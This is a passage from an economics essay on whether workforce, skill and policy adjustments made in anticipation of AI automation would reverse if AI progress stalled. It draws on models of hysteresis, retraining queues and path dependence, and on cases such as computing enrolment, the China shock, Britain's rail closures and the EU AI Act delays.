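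Lower expectations would not solve this problem, because it comes from what AI can already do. A stall might help in one respect, by giving trainees less reason to fear that AI would soon make their expertise worthless. They might then accept lower pay or commit to staying longer. Kellogg Insight mentions such commitments, along with grants and loans, as ways to preserve apprenticeships at a cost.

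*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes how skills can be lost even if every beginner still finds a job. In Ide's model, beginners become as skilled as the expert they work with. When AI takes over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners. The rest learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors themselves.

In Ide's illustration, automation reduces the average number of beginners per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68%, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts can find staff. But output growth per generation falls from 30% to 10%. By the third generation after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

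In Ide's model, the technology improves once and then stays the same, which is already a kind of stall. Growth stays lower because the best experts go on teaching fewer people. If firms returned to the old methods after one generation, growth would recover its old rate, but by Ide's formulas output would stay about 16% below its original path because the lost skill would not be made up, a form of hysteresis. Technology that created new tasks for beginners, or let each expert supervise enough extra projects, would raise growth instead.

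Ide chose these percentages to illustrate the mechanism rather than measuring them, and notes that researchers have little direct evidence on whether AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors. Garicano and Rayo derived their threshold mathematically for an idealised apprenticeship. The payroll data show that firms are hiring fewer beginners, which fits both models, but they don't show who is teaching the beginners still being hired.

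### Radiology and computer science

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. In a survey of Canadian medical students published a few years later, about one in six of those who would otherwise have chosen radiology first said fear that AI would displace radiologists kept them from considering it.

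Hospitals nevertheless kept training radiologists, and in 2025 American programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiology is a weak test of reversal because very little had to be reversed. It does suggest that the number of training places matters more than any one student's enthusiasm. When a well-paid specialty has more applicants than places, another student will take the place of one who is scared off. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and closed programmes, the missing specialists would have been much harder to replace.

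Computer science is a better test because many students did stay away after technology shares crashed in 2000. American universities awarded about 59,500 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2003–04, when students who had enrolled around the time of the crash were graduating, and about 38,000 in 2008–09. The number did not return to its earlier peak until 2014–15. By 2021 it was above 100,000.

Students thus came back in large numbers without anyone intervening, much as *Obsolescence Rents* would imply, but the fall and recovery took eleven years. Assuming both followed straight lines, universities awarded about 118,000 fewer degrees than they would have if annual numbers had stayed at the peak. That overstates the shortfall, since a bubble had inflated the peak, and employers could hire programmers with other degrees or from abroad. Demand for software also grew strongly in those years, so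 this recovery does not prove that students would return to an occupation with flat demand.

Computing enrolment has since fallen again. In autumn 2025, 62% of departments answering a Computing Research Association survey reported fewer undergraduates than a year before. AI is only one possible reason. Students who decided against starting a four-year computing degree that autumn would have graduated in 2029, so employers would still face a smaller graduating class that year even if expectations of automation fell tomorrow.

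### Skills among those who stay

An occupation can lose skill even if its workers stay. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

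The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it, but the study was not an experiment on skill, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The periods were also only months apart, and the doctors were still using AI for other patients, so the study cannot show whether they would have recovered after giving up AI altogether.

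If AI stopped improving, doctors would still have the tools they already use, and their loss of skill would matter mainly when those tools failed. If AI were withdrawn, hospitals would immediately need doctors to work without it, including younger doctors who might never have learned how.

Whole organisations can also lose skills. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner, Lanier Benkard estimated that the company lost nearly 40% of its production experience each year. When output fell, this loss raised the labour needed for each aircraft, but workers could learn again by building more. The lost skills therefore seem recoverable, though recovery is slow and expensive.

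The American nuclear weapons programme lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in some warheads. When officials wanted more of it in the 2000s, they had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering it cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed work on the warheads. Good records would not have been enough, because engineers eventually discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the original workers had not known. Ford had an easier time when its quality-control software fell short of expectations, because it could still find veteran engineers to hire or promote.

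In both cases, production slowed or stopped, whereas AI may keep doing the work while people forget how to do it. Managers would have less warning, because output would look normal until they needed someone to solve a problem that the AI could not.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models this possibility. Adaptive capacity, written z, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it through exploratory work such as diagnosing faults and testing alternatives. If s is the amount of such work, capacity changes at the rate

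ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

The first part describes rebuilding, at a speed set by η, and the second describes decay, at a speed set by ρ. Because the exponent γ is greater than 1, an hour of practice rebuilds less when little skill remains. Battu's reason is that a weakened organisation has also lost mentors and shared routines that would make practice useful.

In the numerical illustration, η is 4, ρ is 1 and γ is 2. Exploratory work, s, is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with full use of a system that gives people answers directly. When s is below 0.5, capacity, z, always declines towards zero. If people then stop using AI, s returns to 0.85, but capacity recovers only if z is still above about 0.046. From 0.10, it eventually climbs back to about 0.95, whereas from 0.04 it keeps declining even though people are doing as much exploratory work as before. As with the subsidy for firms that train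 juniors, temporary help such as intensive retraining would be enough if it raised z above the threshold.

The threshold in this example is very low, so people would have to lose nearly all of their capacity before recovery failed. With less exploratory work to return to, the threshold would be higher, for example about 0.21 at an s of 0.6. Battu has not fitted the model to data, so it cannot be used to estimate how many years of AI use would bring a real profession to the threshold.

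The lack of recovery also depends on the exponent γ being greater than 1. Battu notes that capacity would recover smoothly if γ were between 0 and 1. An exponent above 1 is more plausible for a profession whose mentors have retired than for one doctor who still has skilled colleagues. AI can also increase exploratory work, for instance by asking people to make their own diagnosis before it shows them an answer, and capacity then grows.

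Battu proposes an experiment that could distinguish hysteresis from slow recovery. Researchers would bring different teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, then give them all an unfamiliar problem to solve without help. If the teams' past use of AI still affected their results, and retraining closed the gap, that would be evidence that skill depends on its history. The colonoscopy study measured doctors who were still using AI, so it shows at most a decline in skill, not what happens after AI use ends.

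## How temporary shocks can lower employment for good

Most people who avoid an occupation because of a forecast about AI find work in another one. Total employment falls only if some people end up without a job, and it stays down only if something keeps them out of work after the cause has gone. Economists have argued for forty years about whether recessions cause such lasting falls in national employment.

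### Why European unemployment stayed high

In West Germany, unemployment averaged 0.8% in the 1960s but was 8.4% in 1985. In Britain it peaked at 3.3% between 1945 and 1970 but had reached 12% by 1985. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) contrasted this with the United States, where unemployment rose to 9.7% in 1982 and fell back to 7.5% within two years. They wanted to explain why the effects of Europe's many shocks, including higher oil prices, slower productivity growth and tight monetary policy, lasted so long.

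In standard theory, an economy has a natural rate of unemployment, at which inflation holds steady. If unemployment stays above that rate, inflation should keep falling. By 1985 inflation had stopped falling in Britain and West Germany even though unemployment was very high, so the natural rate had apparently risen. More expensive oil could explain only a temporary rise. It lowers the wages that firms can afford, but wages should eventually adjust, and then the jobs should return.

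Blanchard and Summers considered three ways a shock could keep employment low after its cause had passed. One was that firms might have scrapped so much equipment that they could no longer employ everyone. The two economists doubted this, because several countries had quickly regained full employment after cutting investment in the 1930s or losing factories in the Second World War.

Alternatively, people who are out of work for a long time might lose skills or stop looking for a job. Blanchard and Summers thought this explained part of the problem, but they pointed out that early retirement is hard to undo, so it is unclear why anyone would retire because of a downturn they expect to pass. This objection is weaker for AI, because someone who believes that software has ended her occupation does not expect the downturn to pass.

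They put most weight on bargaining between firms and "insiders", the people who still have jobs. Suppose 100 employees of a factory negotiate their pay each year, and an unexpected slump costs ten of them their jobs. The remaining 90 conduct the next negotiation, and they ask for the highest wage that will probably keep all 90 employed. When demand recovers, the benefit goes into their pay instead of into rehiring the other ten. In the simplest version of the model, leaving out a constant,

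n(t) = n(t−1) + s(t),

where n is the logarithm of employment and s is the effect of surprises in demand or technology. Employment then has a unit root, so one bad surprise lowers it until a good one raises it.

The result depends on how soon the ten lose their votes. If they kept them forever, the group would accept a lower wage to get them rehired, and the slump would have no lasting effect. If they lost their votes after two years, only a long slump would do lasting harm. Blanchard and Summers thought such a rule could explain why British and American unemployment had tended to stay near one level for years and then shift to another.

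### A natural rate that follows unemployment

Ball (2009), in *Hysteresis in Unemployment*, expresses the idea in an equation that does not depend on the mechanism:

U*(t) = (1 − μ)U*(t−1) + μU(t−1).

U is actual unemployment, U* is the natural rate, and μ measures how strongly actual unemployment pulls the natural rate towards itself. If μ is zero, recessions leave the natural rate unchanged.

In *Hysteresis in unemployment*, Ball and Onken (2022) used estimates of the natural rate for 29 countries. They found that keeping unemployment one point above the natural rate for a year raises both unemployment and the natural rate by 0.16 points in the long run, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.16. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and a slump holds unemployment at 9% for three years. The natural rate rises to 5.6% after one year, 6.2% after two and 6.6% after three. When the slump ends, unemployment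 falls to 6.6% instead of 5% and stays there. Getting back to 5% requires a period of unemployment below the natural rate, which usually means rising inflation.

Ball uses the equation for teaching and warns that the real relationship is not so regular. He identified eight cases between 1980 and 2007 in which a developed country's natural rate rose by at least three points. Inflation fell sharply during the period in all eight, as one would expect if weak demand had pushed unemployment up first. If stricter labour laws or stronger unions had raised the natural rate directly, inflation should have held steady or risen. But many countries brought inflation down without a large rise in the natural rate, and the rate hardly moved in the United States and Norway.

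There were also nine large falls in the natural rate. Five coincided with a burst of inflation, which suggests that strong demand had drawn people back into work. The other four, in Finland, Italy, New Zealand and Spain, partly reversed earlier rises without a burst of inflation. Ball suggests that the damage there may have been long-lived rather than permanent. The 17 episodes are good evidence that demand can affect unemployment for a decade or more, but they are too few to show exactly when it does.

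Ball found little support for the insider explanation, because countries with stronger unions did not show more hysteresis. The natural rate rose more where unemployment benefits had no time limit, which fits the idea that people lose touch with the labour market after a long time out of work. In *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025) similarly found that lasting losses of employment come through long-term unemployment and people leaving the labour force, and that these losses fall most heavily on the least productive workers.

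If that is right, the time people spend out of work after a mistaken forecast about AI could matter more than how many lose their jobs at first. Policy could shorten that time. Ball (1999) argued that hysteresis after the recessions of the early 1980s depended largely on how central banks responded. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly, whereas many European central banks kept them high until they were sure inflation was beaten. Central banks would face a similar choice if a stall in AI progress brought down share prices and investment.

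### Places that recovered and workers who did not

Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for a job, so Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, looked at whether people were working at all. He compared Americans from areas that the 2007–9 recession hit hard with those from less affected areas. For each extra percentage point of local unemployment during the recession, the share of working-age people with a job in 2015 was more than 0.3 percentage points lower. The effect was largest for older people and low earners. If it applied across the whole country, it would account for over half of the age-adjusted fall in employment since 2007. This national estimate is less certain, because a comparison between areas cannot detect anything that affected all of them equally.

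Cerra and colleagues point out that GDP in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade after the financial crisis. This is weaker evidence about jobs, because GDP also falls below its trend when productivity grows more slowly.

A recession eventually ends, but a stall in AI progress would leave existing AI in place. Competition from Chinese imports is a closer parallel in this respect, because the imports stopped gaining ground around 2010 but did not go away. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the American areas most exposed to the imports still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. They also found that 86% of the net loss of manufacturing jobs translated into a lower overall employment rate. Economists had expected people to move to areas with more work, but Bertrand (2021) observes in *Comments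 and Discussion* that this broadly did not happen.

AEI's *You Autor Know* objects that many readers have mistaken these results for estimates of the national effect. If cheaper imports created jobs in less exposed areas, the country as a whole lost fewer jobs than the exposed areas did. The objection is sound, but jobs created elsewhere do not help someone who stayed in an exposed area.

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They found that after 2010 the exposed places more than regained the jobs they had lost, but on average the exposed workers did not recover. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants, schools and local health care. They report that almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, and that very few former factory workers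 moved into the new jobs.

A place can therefore have more jobs and a lower employment rate at the same time. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 700 work. Its factory cuts 50 jobs, and over the next ten years shops and clinics create 60, bringing the total to 710. But few of the former factory workers have left, and newcomers have raised the adult population to 1,050, so the share of adults who work has fallen from 70% to 67.6%. Anyone who counted only jobs would conclude that the town had fully recovered. After a stall, a region that had lost office jobs to AI could likewise appear to have recovered while its former clerks were still out of work.

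### Fast recoveries and jobs kept open

National data are more encouraging, since they show that a participation rate can stay low for eight years and still recover. Before the Great Recession, about 83% of Americans aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work. By 2015 the figure had dropped below 81%, and many economists feared that the people who had left would never return. By the end of 2019 it was back to about 83%. This does not contradict Yagan's results, which stop at 2015, and some of the recovery may have come from new people rather than those who had dropped out.

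American unemployment fell much faster after COVID-19 than after the Great Recession. It dropped from nearly 15% in April 2020 to below 4% by the end of 2021, while the earlier fall from 10% to 5% took six years.

One reason is that most of the jobs still existed. In April 2020 about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff, meaning they expected their employers to call them back. In 2009 only about one in ten unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff. Recalled workers do not have to search for a job or start again at the bottom, and their employers do not have to train replacements.

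Recall cannot explain the whole difference, though. The number of Americans who had lost their jobs permanently rose to about 3.7 million in autumn 2020 and was close to its pre-pandemic level by spring 2022. These people had no job to return to, but the government was spending heavily and employers were short of staff, which fits Ball's argument about policy. The original cause of the job losses also went away as shops and restaurants reopened.

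Many European governments paid employers to keep jobs open. Under a short-time work scheme, a firm cuts hours instead of staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany had about 6 million people on its scheme in April 2020, and its unemployment rate rose by less than 1.5 percentage points that year.

The economists Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared Swiss workplaces that were approved for short-time work during the Great Recession with others that were refused. They concluded that the scheme had prevented dismissals, not just postponed them. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that short-time work kept more people on the payroll while firms received it, but had little lasting benefit once the payments ended. Italy's slump lasted for years, and a subsidy meant to carry firms through a temporary drop in demand helps less when demand stays low.

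Employers who cut staff because of AI usually eliminate the job, so the people they dismiss are more like the workers who lost their jobs permanently in 2020 than those who were waiting to be recalled. A government could instead subsidize short-time work in occupations that employers expect AI to take over. Firms would then still have their staff if AI did not take over the work. If it did, the subsidy would have kept people in a declining occupation for a few more years, while others who had lost their jobs immediately were already retraining.

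### A queue for retraining

The number of people who leave work for good may also depend on how many lose their jobs at the same time. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually takes over 35% of work, whatever happens. Only the speed varies. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. If a is the share of the eventual total that firms have already adopted, it grows at the rate

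κa(1 − a),

where κ (kappa) sets the speed. With κ at 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90%. With κ at 1, it takes 4.4 years. Both paths start at 10%, and from there both displace 31.5% of the workforce. On the slower path, at most 2.6% of the workforce loses jobs in any one year. On the faster path, the peak rate is 8.75% a year.

Displaced workers then retrain or search for new work. The system that helps them has limited places and teachers, so the number who succeed each year is

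Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)),

where U is the number waiting and Z is the most that the system can handle in a year. Levy Yeyati's main case sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce, equal to the peak of displacement on the slower path. When hardly anyone is waiting, a worker takes about nine and a half months on average. If the number waiting equals a year's capacity, the average at that rate is nearly 17 months. If it equals four years' capacity, the average is about four years. Adding people to a long queue barely raises the number who get through.

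A worker in the queue can stay there or leave the labour force, perhaps on a disability benefit or a pension. Chances to leave come up at random, about once every three and a half years, and each time she compares the value of leaving with what she expects from staying. A long queue makes staying less attractive because she has to wait longer for a new job. That job may also pay less, because many others finish retraining at about the same time. If 10% of the whole workforce has moved into the sector that absorbs these workers, wages there are about 9% lower.

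Levy Yeyati set the model so that 8.0% of displaced workers leave the workforce on the slower path, matching a figure derived from a January 2024 American survey of displaced workers. On the faster path, 26.0% leave. Those who leave make up about 2.5% of the original workforce on the slower path and 8.2% on the faster one, though both paths end with the same amount of automation. Halving retraining capacity raises the share who leave from 24.4% to 45.3%.

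The faster path also brings the economy the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates how much AI must raise labour productivity, between the starting point and full adoption, for the faster path to break even. If only market output counts, the required gain is 12.0%. About 8.1 points of that make up for the lost work of people who leave, and 3.8 points for the time people spend in the queue. If welfare is the measure, the required gain falls to 7.2%, because time outside work has some value to the people who have it. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the lost earnings, so only 42% of the 8.1 points counts as a loss, while the 3.8 points for the queue stay the same.

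| Retraining capacity, as % of workforce a year | Gain needed to break even in welfare | Gain needed to break even in output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again at the bottom of the table. Capacity there is so low that many people leave even on the slower path, so extra speed does less additional harm. Estimates of the actual gain vary widely, and Levy Yeyati uses two scenarios from OECD research, 4.1% and 9.4%. In the main case, the 9.4% gain passes the welfare test but fails the output test, and the 4.1% gain fails both.

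Nobody has measured the retraining capacity of a real economy, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges, so the table shows what would follow from different guesses. People who leave the labour force in the model are also assumed never to return. The survey behind the 8.0% recorded people who were out of the labour force at one moment, and some of them may have returned later. The mechanism is convincing, but the 26.0% could be far too high or too low.

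### Older workers

In the survey that Levy Yeyati used, the rate of leaving was about 4% among displaced workers aged 20 to 34 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67. The model applies the same rule to everyone, so it cannot show how an ageing workforce would respond.

Some early evidence suggests that AI is already affecting older workers. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research compared Americans aged 55 and over in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early*, the predicted rate at which older programmers stopped working rose from 8.7% to 11.1%, and the rate for accountants and auditors rose from 9.9% to 12.1%. Before ChatGPT, older people in exposed jobs were much less likely to stop working than those in less exposed jobs, but most of that gap has since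 closed.

The increase was in unemployment, not retirement, so these people were still looking for work. Employers who changed their minds within a year could hire many of them back. After three years, more of them would probably be living on pensions. Some older workers may also leave because they don't want to learn a new system, as happened when personal computers spread. A stall would not bring them back, since the new system would still be there.

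Sanzenbacher urges caution about these early results. Cuts to government research may have eliminated some exposed workers' jobs, which would exaggerate AI's effect, while a boom in AI start-ups may be hiding part of it. Even after the increase, older programmers are less likely than older painters to stop working.

### If the gain falls short

Levy Yeyati does not model a stall. In the model, the amount of work that AI eventually takes over is fixed in advance, and everyone knows the whole future path of queues and wages. What follows is an inference from the model's numbers.

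Suppose employers take the faster path because they expect a gain of 9.4%. That is above the 7.2% welfare threshold, so the faster path seems worthwhile. Then AI stops improving, and the gain turns out to be 5%. By then a quarter of the displaced workers have left the labour force, and the economy would have been better off on the slower path.

Not every stall would have this result. If AI stalled when it could take over only 25% of work, and employers had cut no more jobs than that, fewer people would have joined the queue. In Levy Yeyati's calculations, the welfare threshold then drops to 3.8%, so a gain of 5% would be enough. The worst case is that employers cut jobs equal to 35% of work because they expect AI to do that much, but it can do only 25%. There would then be as much upheaval as if AI could do 35% of work, with only the gain from AI that can do 25%.

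The threshold of 7.2% probably understates the advantage of going slowly when a stall is possible, because it compares two paths that displace the same number of people. Suppose everyone realises after 4.4 years that AI has stalled. By then, employers on the faster path have displaced 28% of the workforce, while those on the slower path have displaced less than 7% and can still cancel the cuts that only better AI would have justified. Some of the remaining cuts would go ahead anyway, as existing systems spread.

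Knowing the future would also change what workers do. A claims handler who knew that AI was about to stall would keep looking for work, since insurers would soon want her back. A real claims handler can't know this, so she might retire early because she expects AI progress that never comes. We can't use the model to predict whether she would later return to work. The recovery in American labor force participation after 2015 suggests that some people do return when employers are short of staff, though that recovery was among people under 55.

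### Slower automation and the cost of delay

Firms may adopt AI too quickly even if their forecasts are right. In Levy Yeyati's main case, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. About 1.22 years is the worker's own loss, and the other 1.29 falls on other people in the queue, who wait longer. Five years later, when the queue is shorter, the cost to others is 0.46 years. A firm that pays none of this cost has no reason to wait the five years.

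Levy Yeyati considers the model closest to *Inefficient Automation* (2025), in which Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In their model, displaced workers take a long time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship and automate too fast, so a government would do better to slow them down even if it did not care about inequality. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo argue for taxing new technology or trade temporarily and phasing out the taxes as workers adjust, which gives people time to move before the full shock arrives.

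These arguments all support slowing automation, not stopping it, and slowing it loses output. By Levy Yeyati's formulas, the slower path gives up the equivalent, in present value, of about four and a half years of the full productivity gain. If the full gain is 10%, the loss is 45% of a year's output, which is a lot to give up for a shorter queue. If the gain is 3%, the loss is less than 14%. Delay therefore loses the least when AI turns out to be less useful than people expected, which is also when haste does the most harm.

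An April version of Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) claimed that the best speed is slower than the one the market would produce. The November version only compares particular speeds, without claiming to have found the best one. A government that could not judge the right speed could still add retraining places. It would have to add them early, because instructors take time to train and the queue may already be long by the time it is obvious. In the paper's main case, doubling retraining capacity lowers the welfare threshold for the faster path from 7.2% to 3.4%, and cuts the cost that each extra displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31.

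## Path dependence in rules, schooling and infrastructure

A government that opened retraining centres because it expected AI to displace millions of workers would soon have buildings, teachers and a budget to maintain. If AI then stalled, the centres might have few students, but the teachers would still want their jobs. Laws, school curricula and power lines can also outlast the forecasts behind them. Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, often because each step makes another in the same direction more attractive. The process has reached lock-in when only an outside push can change its course.

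### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of lock-in. New users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each user values the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value.

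If A has 12 users and B has 7, someone who prefers B would get 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 13.5 from B but 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 14 from A, so she chooses A. This happens once A's lead exceeds (10 − 8)/0.5, or 4, by the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. Everyone who arrives later also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. With these numbers, one technology gets that far ahead after about 20 adopters on average, and which one it is depends on chance.

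Efforts to counter A's lead work best early. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 for each new user of B would win back the people who prefer B, but the subsidy would have to exceed 23 when A leads by 50.

A forecast can decide the winner, just as chance can. Suppose A is office software built around AI, and a widely believed forecast temporarily adds 3 to its value. People who prefer B now choose A, because A is worth 11 to them and B is worth 10. After five of them have chosen A, everyone stops believing the forecast. The next person who prefers B would still get 10.5 from A and only 10 from B, so A keeps winning.

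The result depends on some strong assumptions, which Arthur spelled out in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It assumes that users cannot wait to see which technology wins, and that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract the first users.

### The keyboard dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the typewriter keyboard as a real example of path dependence. Christopher Sholes, who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867, rearranged the keys because the metal arms that printed the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, and this led to the QWERTY layout. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rivals soon offered more sensible layouts. By the mid-1890s better machines had removed the original reason for QWERTY, but the industry was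 settling on it.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which developed on QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the layout most typists knew. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adapted. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1932, although David cites US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

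Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that there was an error to correct. They had argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor, partly because Dvorak may have been involved in the Navy's tests. If retraining paid for itself so quickly, employers were giving up profit by not doing it. David answers that a retrained typist could take her new skill to another employer, but this is unconvincing if the cost was recovered in ten days, since most typists stay longer than that.

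Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, people come to regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a better alternative was known and feasible, but people did not choose it. Only the third degree supports the claim that a market or a government has locked itself into a harmful choice it could have avoided.

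Suppose a town pays for a power line to a planned data centre, AI stalls, and the developer never builds. If the forecast was reasonable, the town was merely unlucky. If the developer would have guaranteed the cost but the town never asked, the town made an avoidable mistake. It makes another if it keeps maintaining the line when everyone knows selling it would be cheaper.

There is good evidence that markets can abandon an early leader. Sony's Betamax had almost the whole American market for home video recorders for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, went on sale there in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. In a 2009 laboratory study quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. But anyone who spots an error in a market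 can profit by correcting it, which is rarely true of a law or a school curriculum. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves wrote that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

### Why institutions are harder to change

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that the forces Arthur describes are at least as strong in politics. New institutions are expensive to set up, people learn to work within them, and they become more useful as others follow the same rules. People also adjust to what they expect others to do.

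If a law requires yearly audits of AI systems, the regulator hires staff and writes procedures, and companies train people to follow them. Insurers start to ask for the audit certificate, and universities offer courses for auditors. Each step makes repeal more disruptive, even if the audits find very little.

People cannot switch to a competing legislature the way customers can leave a company with a bad product. The results of a policy are hard to measure, politicians have short time horizons, and most constitutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one. Groups that gain power from a policy can use that power to change other rules in their favour. The auditors in the example would have a strong reason to lobby against repeal, while each company's customers might lose too little from the cost of the audits to organise against the audits.

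Pierson also disagrees with Liebowitz and Margolis about errors that nobody could have foreseen. Liebowitz and Margolis see little to object to in such errors, since nobody could have done better. Pierson replies that social scientists still want to know why a society ended up where it did. Pierson is right when the question is whether adaptation to AI would reverse, because an obsolete rule burdens the people who live under it even if the legislators' mistake was reasonable.

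### How long policies last

A law may last simply because most people want it, so it is hard to measure whether policies really persist. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff got around this by comparing American state referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so the two groups of policies should have been about equally popular when voted on. The full dataset tracks more than 800 policies, starting with votes in 1900.

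A hundred years later, nearly 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with nearly 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but the gap hardly narrowed after that. A few votes could therefore decide whether a state had a policy a century later. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern.

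These findings support Pierson's account of how long policies last, but not his explanation for it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support or that voters change their minds after a policy passes. The explanation that best fits is that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies that were likely to attract more interest afterwards persisted less. Taxes and bills in Congress also persisted less, because legislators often passed a weaker version of what had failed.

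If expectations of AI fell, politicians and journalists would probably pay less attention to it. AI laws already in force could then remain because nobody was interested in repealing them. By the same reasoning, a safety rule that had narrowly failed to pass, or that a government had scrapped to make way for AI, would stay out of force because nobody was interested in reviving it. While AI is constantly in the news, AI laws may be less durable than most.

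### Bombed cities and old river ports

The effects of even enormous shocks on cities can reverse. In a 2002 paper, Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the Allied bombing of 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, which destroyed almost half of their buildings. They found that most of the cities had regained their former size relative to other cities within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima was back on its earlier growth path by about 1975.

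Boatmen in the eastern United States once had to unload their goods at waterfalls and rapids and carry them around the obstacle, and towns grew up at these portage sites. Canals and railways made portage unnecessary more than a century ago. Yet in a 2012 paper, Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found that the sites were still much more densely populated than otherwise similar places along the same rivers, with no sign that the difference was fading.

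These findings can be reconciled because in both cases people went where they expected others to be. The bombs destroyed buildings but left harbours, road networks, land titles and the expectation that other people would come back. The portage towns lost their original purpose, but by then residents and businesses had other reasons to be near one another. A temporary shock had little effect unless it changed where people expected others to be.

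This suggests that a short AI scare would do little lasting damage to a financial district if banks still expected their competitors and clients to return. A town that grew around data centres might also survive a stall if it had already attracted enough other employers. Many such towns probably wouldn't have enough, because data centres employ few people once construction ends.

### Britain's closed railways

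A closer parallel to anticipatory adaptation is the closure of much of Britain's railway network in the 1960s. In 1963 Richard Beeching, the chairman of British Railways, proposed closing 2,363 stations and about 5,000 miles of route. Many of these lines were already losing money, so the closures were partly a response to existing conditions. But Beeching also relied on forecasts, including the assumption that people who lost their local station would drive to the nearest one still open. Many drove the whole way instead. Rail travel kept declining until the early 1980s, then more than doubled by 2019.

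The line from Edinburgh through the Scottish Borders to Carlisle closed in 1969. In 2015 the northern 30 miles reopened at a cost of £294 million, or nearly £10 million a mile. Engineers had to replace missing bridges and find a way around places where people had built on the old route. The other two-thirds is still closed.

The line to Okehampton in Devon lost its regular passenger trains in 1972, but the track stayed in place because a quarry used it. The government restored a regular service in 2021 for about £40 million, roughly £3 million a mile. The two projects differed in other ways, but much of the saving came from keeping the route intact. Someone who cuts capacity because of a forecast can therefore make the decision much cheaper to reverse by keeping what the service would need to restart.

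### AI laws delayed and replaced

Legislators have already postponed or replaced some AI rules, though not because they expect less of AI. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU amended the Act in June, and those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover will follow on 2 August 2028.

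The delay arose partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. The amendments also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), said the amendments kept the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, agrees that little changed and complains that Brussels merely gave itself more time.

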